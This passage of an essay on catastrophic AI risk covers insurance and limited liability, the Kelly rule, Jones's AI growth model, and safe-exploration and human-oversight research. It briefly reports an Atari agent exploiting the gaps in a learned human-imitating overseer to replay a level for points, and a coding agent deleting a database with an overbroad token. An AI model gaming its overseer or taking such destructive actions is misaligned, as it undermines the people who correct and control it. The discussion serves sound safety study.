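The largest AI developers doubt that insurance would cover the worst outcomes. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover catastrophic losses, according to Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that such losses may also be beyond insurers' expertise. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

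Companies list even unlikely dangers in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning about a worst-case AI disaster is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. A real loss is more informative, and Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

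Anthropic could easily pay the settlement itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at about $131 billion, enough for 87 settlements of that size. Anthropic could also sell shares to raise more, though investors might pay little for them after a disaster.

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but don't have to pay its remaining debts. If an accident with probability $p$ would cause harm $H$, and the company can pay at most $A$, the expected harm and the owners' expected loss are

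$$pH \qquad\text{and}\qquad p\min(H, A).$$

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar accident. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 billion. A safety measure that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. It would save the owners only $0.5 billion, so a company that cares only about its owners' money would not pay for it.

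The assistant that counted a loss of 100 points as a loss of 10 had the same incentive, but its owner could try to correct this by changing its rewards. Here the owners themselves lack the incentive to correct the problem, and larger court awards make no difference once the company has nothing left to pay. Executives may still choose safety out of conscience or because a regulator requires it, but the prospect of bankruptcy gives them no reason to prefer a trillion-dollar accident to a ten-trillion-dollar one.

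### Can insurance make AI safer?

Compulsory insurance could restore the missing incentive. If the company in the example had to insure against the full trillion dollars, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year, whatever the company was worth. Taking the $2 billion safety measure would cut the premium to $5 billion, so the company would save $3 billion overall. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's work, and it could gather evidence from many clients about what causes accidents.

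The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections of boilers, which often exploded at the time. Insurers could play a similar role for driverless cars. Claims come in every year, so an operator that reduces its crashes can show an insurer the evidence and ask for a lower premium.

The incentive depends on whether the insurer can tell that a safety measure works. If it can't, the premium stays at $10 billion whether or not the company pays for the measure, and the company has less reason to be careful than it would without cover. Boiler inspectors could learn which faults to look for by examining the remains of many explosions. Hinton reports that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, so insurers cannot simply require the precautions they already know. If a type of accident has never happened, the clean record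 gives only an upper bound on its probability, and that bound may be far too high to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

The insurer must also be able to pay. An insurer that has only $100 billion but sells a trillion-dollar policy is also protected by limited liability, and it can profit from the premiums in every year without a disaster. Strict capital rules would stop it from selling the policy. The developer would then have to go without cover or, if the law required it, stop the activity.

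The way the US insures nuclear plants offers a partial solution. The law requires the owner of each plant to buy about $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident all the owners must contribute to a fund of roughly $16 billion. AI developers could share a fund in the same way, which would also give each of them a reason to watch the others' safety. But the nuclear fund is also capped, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any harm above the cap.

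## Applying the Kelly rule to civilization

Insurance cannot compensate people for a catastrophe that kills everyone. For risks on that scale, some writers return to the gambling analogy and treat civilization as the bettor. The blogger Scott Alexander does so explicitly in the essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). Alexander favors technology and thinks people were too cautious about nuclear power and new housing. The essay argues that a world that invents gasoline, refrigerants and medicines is far better than one that never tries, even though these inventions sometimes cause harm.

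But a Kelly bettor never stakes everything, even on a great bet, and Alexander argues that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power and half of them go badly, they suffer some accidents and still end up better off. If they try ten technologies that each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024.

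That last figure doesn't depend on the Kelly rule, because repeated risks of permanent ruin compound for anyone. The Kelly rule would add something if it gave a reason to refuse even one all-in bet at excellent odds and told us how much to stake instead.

### Why follow the rule at all?

One defense of the rule comes from ergodicity economics, a research program led by the physicist Ole Peters. In Peters's sense, a quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average across many people, which is often not true of wealth. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, give the example of a fair coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a single gambler who keeps playing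 loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, the average is 131 times the starting sum, while a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 0.5% of the starting sum left. A gambler who stakes a quarter of the bankroll each time, the Kelly amount for this coin, gains about 0.6% per toss.

Economists usually attribute such caution to people's tastes. In expected utility theory, a utility function describes how much a person values each level of wealth, and the person chooses the option with the highest average utility. Peters and Adamou instead derive the function from the person's circumstances. They look for a transformation $v(x)$ of wealth $x$ whose changes have the same average over time as across people. This is $v(x) = x$ if wealth changes by fixed amounts, as it does for someone who lives on wages, and $v(x) = \log x$ if it changes by percentages, as investments do. On this account,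 a gambler who prefers more money and faces a long series of bets can follow the Kelly rule without any particular dislike of risk.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* provides some experimental support for this. People's choices in the experiment roughly fitted logarithmic utility when their wealth changed by percentages and linear utility when it changed by fixed amounts.

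The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the Kelly rule for decades. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defends the rule in practice but concedes Samuelson's main points, that it maximizes average utility only for people whose utility is logarithmic and that even a long series of good bets can end badly. Ziemba describes 1,000 simulated bettors who each started with $1,000 and made 700 Kelly bets with a 14% advantage. The median bettor finished with about $17,000, but 13% did not finish ahead, and the unluckiest finished with $18.

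Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, works out how much the choice of utility matters. For an investor dividing savings between a risky fund and a safe account, the best share to put in the fund is

$$\theta = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the fund's average return, $r$ is the safe return and $\sigma$ is the fund's volatility. The number $\gamma$, called risk aversion, measures how quickly extra money loses its value to the investor. Logarithmic utility has $\gamma = 1$, and only then does the formula agree with maximizing growth. If the fund returns three percentage points more than the safe account and has a volatility of 20%, the growth-maximizing share is 75%. An investor with $\gamma = 2$ wants half of that, which is the half Kelly stake, and one with $\gamma = 3$ wants a third.

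Toda also complains that maximizing growth gives no guidance on how much to spend at each stage of life, and that the program makes few testable predictions. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) is also critical, and Toda cites it for its criticism of the experiment. "Pseudoscience" seems too harsh, because Peters and Adamou do predict that people's apparent tastes will change with their circumstances. But the complaint about spending is fair, and it applies to a civilization because its members have to live on its wealth now.

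The two camps also disagree about whether an argument about growth can correct someone's values. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* objects that a free choice of utility function "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". Suppose someone values a second inhabited Earth as much as the first, and can repeatedly take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the number of Earths and a 49% chance of losing them all. After ten bets, the average number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any are left is 0.12%. Peters would call this a guaranteed loss in the long run. A reply to the forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* gives the other side's answer: "If you are truly risk neutral, ruin games are good." The person understands the odds and still wants the higher average. Most of us would reject the bet because we don't share those values, and the mathematics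 of growth can't settle that disagreement.

Growth arguments also need a long series of bets, and a civilization may face its largest gamble only once. Peters and Adamou prefer one option to another if the probability that it leaves the person richer approaches 1 over time. Suppose a cautious policy gives 2% growth forever, while a risky policy carries a single 1% chance of extinction and otherwise gives 10% growth forever. In the long run, the risky policy has a 99% chance of being ahead and the cautious policy has a 1% chance. Neither meets the standard, so the theory doesn't rank them. If the 1% risk recurred every year, the cautious policy would meet the standard. The growth argument therefore supports Alexander's case against endlessly repeated all-in bets, but it doesn't rule out a single one.

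### Teaching the growth argument to a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize its expected total reward. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when this total behaves like Peters's coin. An agent trained with a standard algorithm could choose how much to stake on the coin. It did better than an agent that staked everything, but still ended with less than it started with.

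Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies. One uses a record of past returns to work out how to rescale them, much as Peters and Adamou take the logarithm of wealth. Another adds an estimate of recent percentage growth to the agent's objective. A third makes the agent face the same choice many times within each training run, so that losses compound while it learns. All three improved results on the coin, but researchers have tried them only in simple settings, such as a simulated lunar lander.

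Each method requires one running total whose growth the agent can track, such as a bankroll. A fatal risk is harder to learn about this way, as another example from the review shows. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10 but goes through a crowd, where someone permanently wrecks the robot on one trip in a hundred. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so an agent that judges each trip separately takes the direct route until someone wrecks the robot.

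Until then, the robot's record shows a steady 90 points per trip, so a growth estimate based on it would not reflect the danger. If the designer knows about the 1% risk, ordinary expected value gives the right answer, as long as the calculation includes future trips. By the 23rd trip, the safe route has the higher expected total.

Average incomes have grown for two centuries, and that record includes no extinction. It is also unclear what civilization's equivalent of a gambler's bankroll should be, since people care about health and freedom as well as income.

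### How much protection a logarithm gives

Someone with logarithmic utility and $1 million would accept a fair coin flip that left them with $1 if they lost and anything above $1 trillion if they won. Using base-10 logarithms, $1 has a utility of 0, $1 million has 6 and $1 trillion has 12, so a flip between $1 and $1 trillion has an average utility of 6, the same as keeping the million. Few millionaires would accept even a somewhat larger prize. With $\gamma = 2$, the utility of wealth $w$ is $-1/w$, which is always below zero. A millionaire with this utility would refuse any even chance of falling to $500,000 or less, however large the prize.

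Log utility rules out only the loss of everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The advice therefore depends on what counts as zero. As *The Kelly Criterion* points out, a gambler who loses all their money can still earn more. Suppose a gambler has $100 and expects to earn $50,000 later. The Kelly stake on the 60/40 coin is 20% of the combined sum, or about $10,000, so this gambler should bet the entire $100 on one toss.

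For a civilization, the equivalent of future earnings is whatever would survive the worst outcome. If enough people and knowledge would survive to rebuild, a very large gamble may maximize expected log utility. If the worst outcome is extinction and we count that as zero, maximizing expected log utility rules out any action with any chance of causing it, even one in a trillion. But doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction, so every option has an expected utility of minus infinity and the rule can't rank them.

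### The price of survival in a growth model

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, avoids the infinity by giving death a utility of zero and life a positive one. In the simplest version of the model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI that raises consumption by $g = 10\%$ a year and carries a risk of extinction of $\delta = 1\%$ a year. It should continue until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

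where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so $v$ is roughly 6. Since $g/\delta$ is 10, society should run the AI until people are rich enough for $v$ to reach 10.

With log utility, $v$ rises so slowly with consumption that moving it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase. The table gives results for three values of $\gamma$. The last column comes from a second version of the model, in which society takes a single risk of extinction in return for unlimited consumption.

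| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Largest single risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Anything short of certainty |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 2.6% |

A planner with log utility therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction. On the model's scale, life today is worth 6 and life after the 55-fold increase is worth 10, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is better than a certain 6. A Kelly bettor who counted extinction as zero wealth would refuse the same gamble at any odds. Both use a logarithm, but they assign different values to extinction, and the logarithm doesn't determine that value.

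The results also depend heavily on the level of risk. Jones made up the 1% figure to illustrate the trade-off, and also tries 2%. At 2%, society should not run the AI at all for any $\gamma$ in the table. The recommendation changes at about 1.7% a year. A football bettor needs hundreds of results to distinguish a 55% chance from a 60% chance, and nobody has any results with which to distinguish a 1% annual risk of extinction from a 2% one.

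Longer lives make larger risks acceptable. Suppose the AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With $\gamma = 2$, the largest acceptable one-time risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

If society gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk without longer lives falls from the 7% in the table to about 3%. With longer lives, it rises from 30% to 91%, because all the future generations would live longer too.

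These figures depend on Jones's assumption that enough extra consumption can make up for a lower chance of survival. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse than that, and Jones acknowledges that they might accept less risk. The model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

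### Can civilization make a smaller bet?

A bettor can stake 20% of a bankroll, but it is hard to say what staking 20% of civilization would mean. The stake is whatever a failure would destroy, so cutting the research budget to a fifth doesn't reduce it if the cheaper research can still produce a fatal system. Going ahead with a probability of 20% makes the bet less likely to happen, but everything is still at stake if it does.

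Splitting up a risk reduces it only if people learn something between the steps and can act on it. A 10% risk of extinction divided into ten equal steps is about 1% per step, and anyone who takes all ten steps regardless still runs a 10% risk. This limits a natural objection to Alexander, which is that AI development looks like a series of small bets because companies build many systems and can stop if the early ones go badly.

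Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new technology would kill everyone if fully deployed. A small trial can't do lasting harm, and it reveals the danger four times out of five if the danger exists. If people go ahead only when the trial shows no danger, the chance of extinction falls from 10% to 2%. New drugs go through similar trials, where a bad reaction harms a few volunteers and stops the program.

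The trial must be able to reveal the danger, or passing it leaves the risk at 10%. Some failures may appear only when an AI system is more capable or more widely used than it was in the trial. The developer must also be able to stop the deployment. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. Staged deployment restores small stakes when an early failure would be limited, visible and similar to the failure people fear later. Similarity is the hardest of these conditions to check in advance.

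Refusing the technology isn't always the safe choice either. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, and an AI with a one-time extinction risk of 5% would permanently halve that annual risk. The chance of surviving 200 years is 82% without the AI and 86% with it, so even someone who cares only about survival should take the gamble. The rule "never bet everything" can't decide between the two options, because both risk extinction.

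Waiting may be better still. Ten years of delay would add about 0.5 percentage points of risk, because the other dangers would stay at 0.1% a year instead of falling to 0.05%. If safety research in those years cut the AI's one-time risk from 5% to 3%, the chance of surviving the 200 years would rise to 87%. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the best choice could be to act at once or never. The comparison at least includes the risk of waiting, which the Kelly rule leaves out because a gambler who sits out a toss loses nothing.

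### Many bettors, one bankroll

The Kelly rule is for a bettor who owns the whole bankroll. Advanced AI has several developers, and each can endanger people who had no say in the decision. Rozendal (2020), in *The problem of collective ruin*, applies the gambler's ruin to this situation. Each decision-maker may find a small risk of a shared catastrophe worth taking. Rozendal compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone makes the individually better choice and ends up worse off.

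Suppose twenty actors can each take a step that has an independent 1% chance of destroying everything but would otherwise make the actor's own future 3% more valuable. Each actor gains on average by taking the step, whatever the others do, because 0.99 × 1.03 is slightly more than 1. If all twenty take it, the total risk is 18%, even though each actor kept its own risk to 1%, and the expected value of each actor's future falls to about 84% of what it would have been if nobody had acted.

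The 18% depends on the risks being independent. If all twenty use the same method and it is either safe or fatal for everyone, the total could be as low as 1%. But having many actors also adds risk when each has to estimate the danger for itself. Suppose an action is too dangerous to take, and each actor has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If twenty actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 88%.

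The actors may also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In Jones's model, people who consume less place a lower value on a year of life relative to consumption, so they have more reason to gamble on growth. With $\gamma = 2$ and an extinction risk of 2% a year, an average American should refuse to run the AI, but anyone who consumes less than about 86% of the American average should want to run it for at least a while. Most of the world's population falls below that level, and no single stake would suit everyone who shares the risk.

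Rozendal advises against any action that could raise the risk of existential catastrophe unless it has clear benefits that outweigh the danger. If only one of the twenty actors follows this advice, the total risk falls from 18.2% to 17.4%. To keep the total to 1%, all twenty would have to accept a limit of about 0.05% each, and each would need a way to check that the others were keeping to it.

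## What people must specify for safe exploration

Twenty developers can each keep to a 0.05% risk of catastrophe only if they agree on what counts as a catastrophe. A gambler is ruined when his money reaches zero, and the law sets a threshold for insurers, but a robot learning to clear a table has no such number. Researchers on safe exploration, which means learning by trial without breaking stated limits, have built algorithms that provably stay within limits while they learn, but people have to specify those limits first.

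### A budget for harm

Much of this research starts from the constrained decision process. It describes an agent that moves from state to state. Each action earns a reward $r$ and may also incur a cost $c$, which stands for harm. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$, or rule for choosing actions, that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le d,$$

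where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 and $d$ is the budget for harm.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that keeping reward and cost separate stops an agent from earning a high score through harmful behavior. However much reward is on offer, the agent's total harm can't exceed the budget $d$. But the agent can choose which harms make up that total, so the budget makes different harms interchangeable.

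Suppose scuffing a wall counts as a harm of 1 and breaking someone's arm counts as 100. If the limit on expected harm is 1 per run, a robot may scuff a wall in every run or take a 1% chance of breaking an arm. A robot that takes that chance in each of 1,000 runs breaks about ten arms and stays within the limit. Raising the value for a broken arm to 10,000 lowers the permitted rate to one arm in 10,000 runs, but the robot can still trade one broken arm for 10,000 scuffs. Discounting also makes late harm count less than early harm. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a harm 200 steps into a run counts for 13% of its size, so a harm of 7 at that point fits within the limit of 1.

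A designer can prevent one kind of harm from being traded for another by setting a separate limit for each. If every injury counts as 1 and nothing is discounted, an injury limit of 0.001 means at most a 0.1% chance of an injury per run, though counting this way treats a bruise the same as a death. The limits also add up, so fifty kinds of harm limited to 0.1% each allow up to a 5% chance that at least one happens in a run. The designer also has to think of all fifty.

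A safe set contains the states a designer has declared acceptable. The agent must be in one of these states at every step, so it cannot make up for a violation by behaving safely at other times. A rover that has driven on flat ground for a month is no more permitted to try a 35-degree slope than it was on the first day. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) argue in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that respecting a limit only on average is not enough when a single violation can cause damage.

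### Three algorithms from 2026

How can a rover stay on safe ground before it knows where the safe ground is? Murali and colleagues start it in a small area that people know to be safe and let it measure the slope as it drives. It then uses a smoothness bound $L$, the most that the slope can change per unit of distance. If $u(s')$ is a cautious upper estimate of the slope at a place $s'$ in the safe set, the rover may add a new place $s$ whenever

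$$u(s') + L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert \le q,$$

where $q$ is the steepest acceptable slope. The rover must also have a safe route to the new place and a safe route back, since a flat patch that it couldn't leave would be an absorbing state.

For example, suppose the slope limit is 29 degrees, a rise of about 0.55 meters per meter, and the smoothness bound is a change in slope of at most 0.08 from one map cell to the next. From a cell with a slope of at most 0.35, the rover can certify ground two cells away, where the slope can't exceed 0.51, but not three cells away, where it could reach 0.59. If the slope can really change by 0.15 per cell, as it might near the rim of a crater, the ground certified two cells away could have a slope of 0.65, or 33 degrees. The guarantee then fails because the smoothness bound was wrong, even if all the rover's measurements are accurate.

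*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to robots that don't always go where they are steered, such as a rover that skids on sand. Before a move, the robot has to consider every place it might plausibly end up.

Wendl and colleagues keep the budget and add a fallback policy, a cautious way of behaving that comes from a simulator or from old data. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback for the rest of the run. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 5, because the total is 9. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11, so the fallback takes over. In the agent's simulated practice runs, a handover ends the run with only the reward the fallback would earn, so the agent learns to look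 for better routes that don't need the fallback.

| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | Safe Exploration via Policy Priors (SOOPER) | Computationally Efficient Safe Exploration (CoLSafe-MDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | A sensor reading, such as an object's tilt | A cost for each action in each state | A sensor reading, such as slope |
| Limit | A threshold for the reading | A budget for expected cost per run | A threshold for the reading |
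| Safe starting point | An area where the agent can always remain | A fallback policy that keeps within the budget | A set of safe states |
| Smoothness bound | How fast safety can change | How fast costs, rewards and the effects of actions can change | How fast safety and rewards can change |
| Other knowledge | The probabilities of where each move leads | The type of random noise | Exactly where each move leads |
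| Guarantee | A high probability of staying within the threshold | With high probability, expected cost within the budget in every run | A chosen probability (95% in the tests) of never crossing the threshold |
| Example of a test | 80 runs on simulated grids | A remote-controlled race car avoiding tires, five repetitions | Terrain data from Mars |
| Result | No violations, against 65% of runs for an older method | Average cost within the budget and about twice the fallback's reward | No violations, against one for an older method |

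Safe Stochastic Explorer did best in its simplest tests, on the grids, where the robot reached its goal in all 80 runs even though it moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time. In a simulation without a grid, the robot crossed the threshold in 6.8% of 425 runs, compared with 49.8% for the older method. Shinde and colleagues blame these violations mainly on poor settings in the statistical model that estimates safety. People chose those settings, so safe exploration also depends on people choosing them well.

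People also decide how much caution to give up to complete the task. In a variant of the algorithm, a robot that finds no safe way forward gradually lowers the confidence it requires. The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 70% to 88%, and the share with a violation rose from 6.8% to 9.9%.

The results for SOOPER are averages. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues estimated each cost from 128 runs. Their theorem guarantees that the average cost stays within the budget, but an average doesn't show how much harm the worst run did. The agent is also reset after each run. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with strict limits on particular states.

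Murali and colleagues report that their algorithm certified 1,979 safe states in the Mars test, nearly three times as many as the older method. But the map has only 1,600 cells, and a sixth of them are unsafe, so the count either includes something other than distinct cells or contains an error. The finding of no violations doesn't depend on this count.

None of these algorithms works out what counts as harm. In another of Shinde and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm has to push past containers of unknown weight. The safety measure is a container's tilt in degrees plus up to 5 points for how close the arm is, and the threshold is 23, so a tilt of more than 18 degrees can count as unsafe. The measure doesn't include dents. The researchers also assume that the containers hardly affect one another, so the algorithm can't predict that one will knock over its neighbor.

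This experiment also shows a problem with giving an agent several limits at once. The arm works out a separate safe set for each container and stays where all the sets overlap. That protects every container, but the overlap may exclude places the arm must pass through to get back, so the algorithm can no longer guarantee the arm's return.

### Ruin with two accounts

Insurers face a similar choice of limits when they can't move money freely between parts of the business. Suppose an insurer sells motor and property cover through two separate companies, each with a reserve of €10 million. In a given year, each company has a 10% chance of a €15 million claim and a 1% chance of a €25 million claim, independently of the other. Otherwise it has no claims, and we can ignore premiums. The table shows what happens if the motor company has a €15 million claim and the property company has none, followed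 by the overall chance of ruin.

| Definition of ruin | Motor claim of €15 million, no property claim | Chance of ruin in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Either company fails | Ruined | 20.8% |
| The combined reserve falls below zero | Solvent, with €5 million left | 3.0% |
| Both companies fail | Solvent | 1.2% |

A supervisor who accepts a 2% chance of ruin would approve this insurer under the last definition and reject it under the other two, although the reserves and the odds are the same. Timing can matter too. *Asymptotics for Bivariate Risk Models with Random-Size Clusters of Dependent Claims* (Lu and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the case where both lines of business fail by a given date from the case where both are below zero at the same moment. If the motor company fails in March and recovers before the property company fails in October, only the first case has happened.

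The general theory replaces the single ruin threshold with a region. In *Multivariate Ruin in Lévy-driven Insurance Risk Models under Heavy Tails* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2026), the insurer can choose from a wide class of "ruin sets", and ruin occurs when its reserves enter the chosen set, which is the complement of a safe set.

The choice also affects how much extra capital reduces the risk. Suppose the two lines are independent and the chance of a claim above $x$ shrinks like $1/x^2$. By Das and Fasen-Hartmann's formulas, doubling a large amount of capital divides by four the chance that at least one line fails within a fixed period, and by sixteen the chance that both do. The chance that both fail drops more because it takes two huge claims, one in each line. If a single storm can cause huge claims in both lines, doubling the capital may divide the chance that both fail by only four.

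Das and Fasen-Hartmann also treat fungibility as a matter of degree. Suppose a line with money left over can transfer a share $\omega$ of it to a line in deficit. Write $z_j$ for the reserve of line $j$. With the same $\omega$ for every line, ruin occurs when

$$\omega \sum_{z_j>0} z_j \;<\; \sum_{z_j<0} |z_j|.$$

In the example, the motor company is €5 million short and the property company has a surplus of €10 million, so the group survives if it can transfer at least half of the surplus. If $\omega$ is 0, a deficit in any company ruins the group, and if $\omega$ is 1, the group is ruined only when its combined total is negative. *Multivariate Subexponential Distributions and Their Applications* (2015) covers the case where transfers have a cost. If moving €1 to the motor company uses up €1.50 of the property company's money, covering the deficit takes €7.5 million and the group survives.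 If moving €1 uses up more than €2, the surplus can't cover the deficit and the group is ruined.

A robot's designer has to answer the same question about harms, usually without a contract or a market price to rely on. Avoiding scuffs on walls, however many, doesn't make up for a broken arm, so here $\omega$ is 0, and the designer needs a separate limit for each harm. An expected-cost budget instead assumes that the harms are fully exchangeable.

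### Learning the limits from a person

In an older experiment, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid writing down a safety measure. Their paper, *Trial without Error*, defined a catastrophe as any action that a human overseer finds unacceptable under all circumstances. The overseer didn't have to describe these actions in advance, only block them as they came up.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers while AI agents learned three Atari video games. For about four hours per game, an overseer watched every frame at reduced speed, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions, and it supervised the agent from then on. Since nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, they picked some events to stand in for catastrophes:

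- In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it must not die on the first level.

The agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Road Runner was harder partly because dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level for more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently didn't classify this as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of twenty.

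Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them worked worse. In Pong, an agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone but kept forgetting. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of trying a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

The biggest obstacle was the human labor. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time to judge one frame, $N$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the overseer must watch for each of them. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. But a fresh agent attempts catastrophes often. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt one about every 100,000 frames, and labeling would then take 110 days of continuous work. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in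 which an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the dangerous ledges, they expected at least a year.

People need longer to label a safer agent's actions, because it provides fewer examples of what to block. Saunders and colleagues suggested asking the overseer only near danger or in unfamiliar states, and using agents that can predict a catastrophe without attempting one. In DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, users judge imagined rather than real behavior. The resulting model learned to detect unsafe states the agent had never visited, though the researchers tested it with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game.

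Human operators still commonly take over from robots during training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most such systems rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its method gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the human as a backup. This saves labor, but somebody still has to notice when the second agent misses something.

### A conservative region instead of a list

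Perhaps people don't need to list or label catastrophes if they mark out a region well inside the limits and keep the agent there. A fence around a factory robot protects passers-by from crushed hands and from accidents that nobody has imagined. Shinde and colleagues similarly say that the bounds people set for their method don't need to be accurate, because bounds that are too cautious keep the robot safe and only make it less useful.

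The deletion at PocketOS supports this reply. If the access token had worked only for web domains, as the founder intended, the coding agent could not have deleted the database with it, even if nobody had foreseen the agent's wrong guess. But a conservative region protects people only if its real boundary is where they think it is.

The region also has to restrict the right things. A fence limits where a robot can go but not what its camera records, just as a bank balance doesn't measure harm to customers. The designer needs to know the ways the agent can affect the world, but not every accident that could happen.

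Caution can also make an agent less successful at its task. In the simulated container experiments, assuming more randomness in the arm's movements cut violations from two runs in 55 to none, but the number of successful runs fell from 45 to 42. These differences are in the expected direction but too small to be reliable. An agent whose job is to repair live databases or write to customers may be unable to do useful work within any region that excludes every serious harm.

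A rover can safely expand the area it explores because nearby ground is usually similar. With software, two delete commands may differ by a single word, yet one removes a test copy and the other removes the only copy. There is therefore no useful limit on how much safety can change between similar commands. An agent that has run out of commands known to be safe can't infer that the next one is safe because it resembles the last. It has to stop or ask somebody, and if it asks, any guarantee depends on what that person knows.

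## Asking for help or abstaining when losses have no floor

A gambler has two advantages over an AI agent that must stop or ask for help when in doubt. The gambler can lose no more than the bankroll, and can keep it by skipping the bet. The agent may cause a loss far larger than anything it could earn. Some researchers have worked out what an agent can still guarantee when losses have no limit, if it can ask a mentor (a person or trusted policy that tells it what to do) or abstain (take a default action assumed to do no harm).

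### Two untried buttons

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. One leads to a very good outcome forever and the other to a very bad one, and nothing about the buttons shows which is which. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

No learner can do better than guess. There are two possible worlds, one where button 1 is good and one where button 2 is good. Before it presses anything, the agent has the same information in both worlds, so it presses button 1 with the same probability $q$ in both. If the good outcome is worth $M$ and the bad one $-M$, the agent expects

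$$(2q-1)M \quad\text{or}\quad (1-2q)M,$$

depending on the world. These two numbers add up to zero, so in at least one world the agent expects zero or less, while somebody who knew the answer would get $M$. Tossing a coin is as good as any other method, and the expected shortfall grows without limit as $M$ does. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it has no evidence to reason from.

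Like an agent that doesn't know which button is right, a gambler trying out two slot machines doesn't know which is better. But a bad first pull costs the gambler only one unit, and the next pull can go to the other machine. If the agent presses the wrong button, it learns which one was right too late to use that knowledge.

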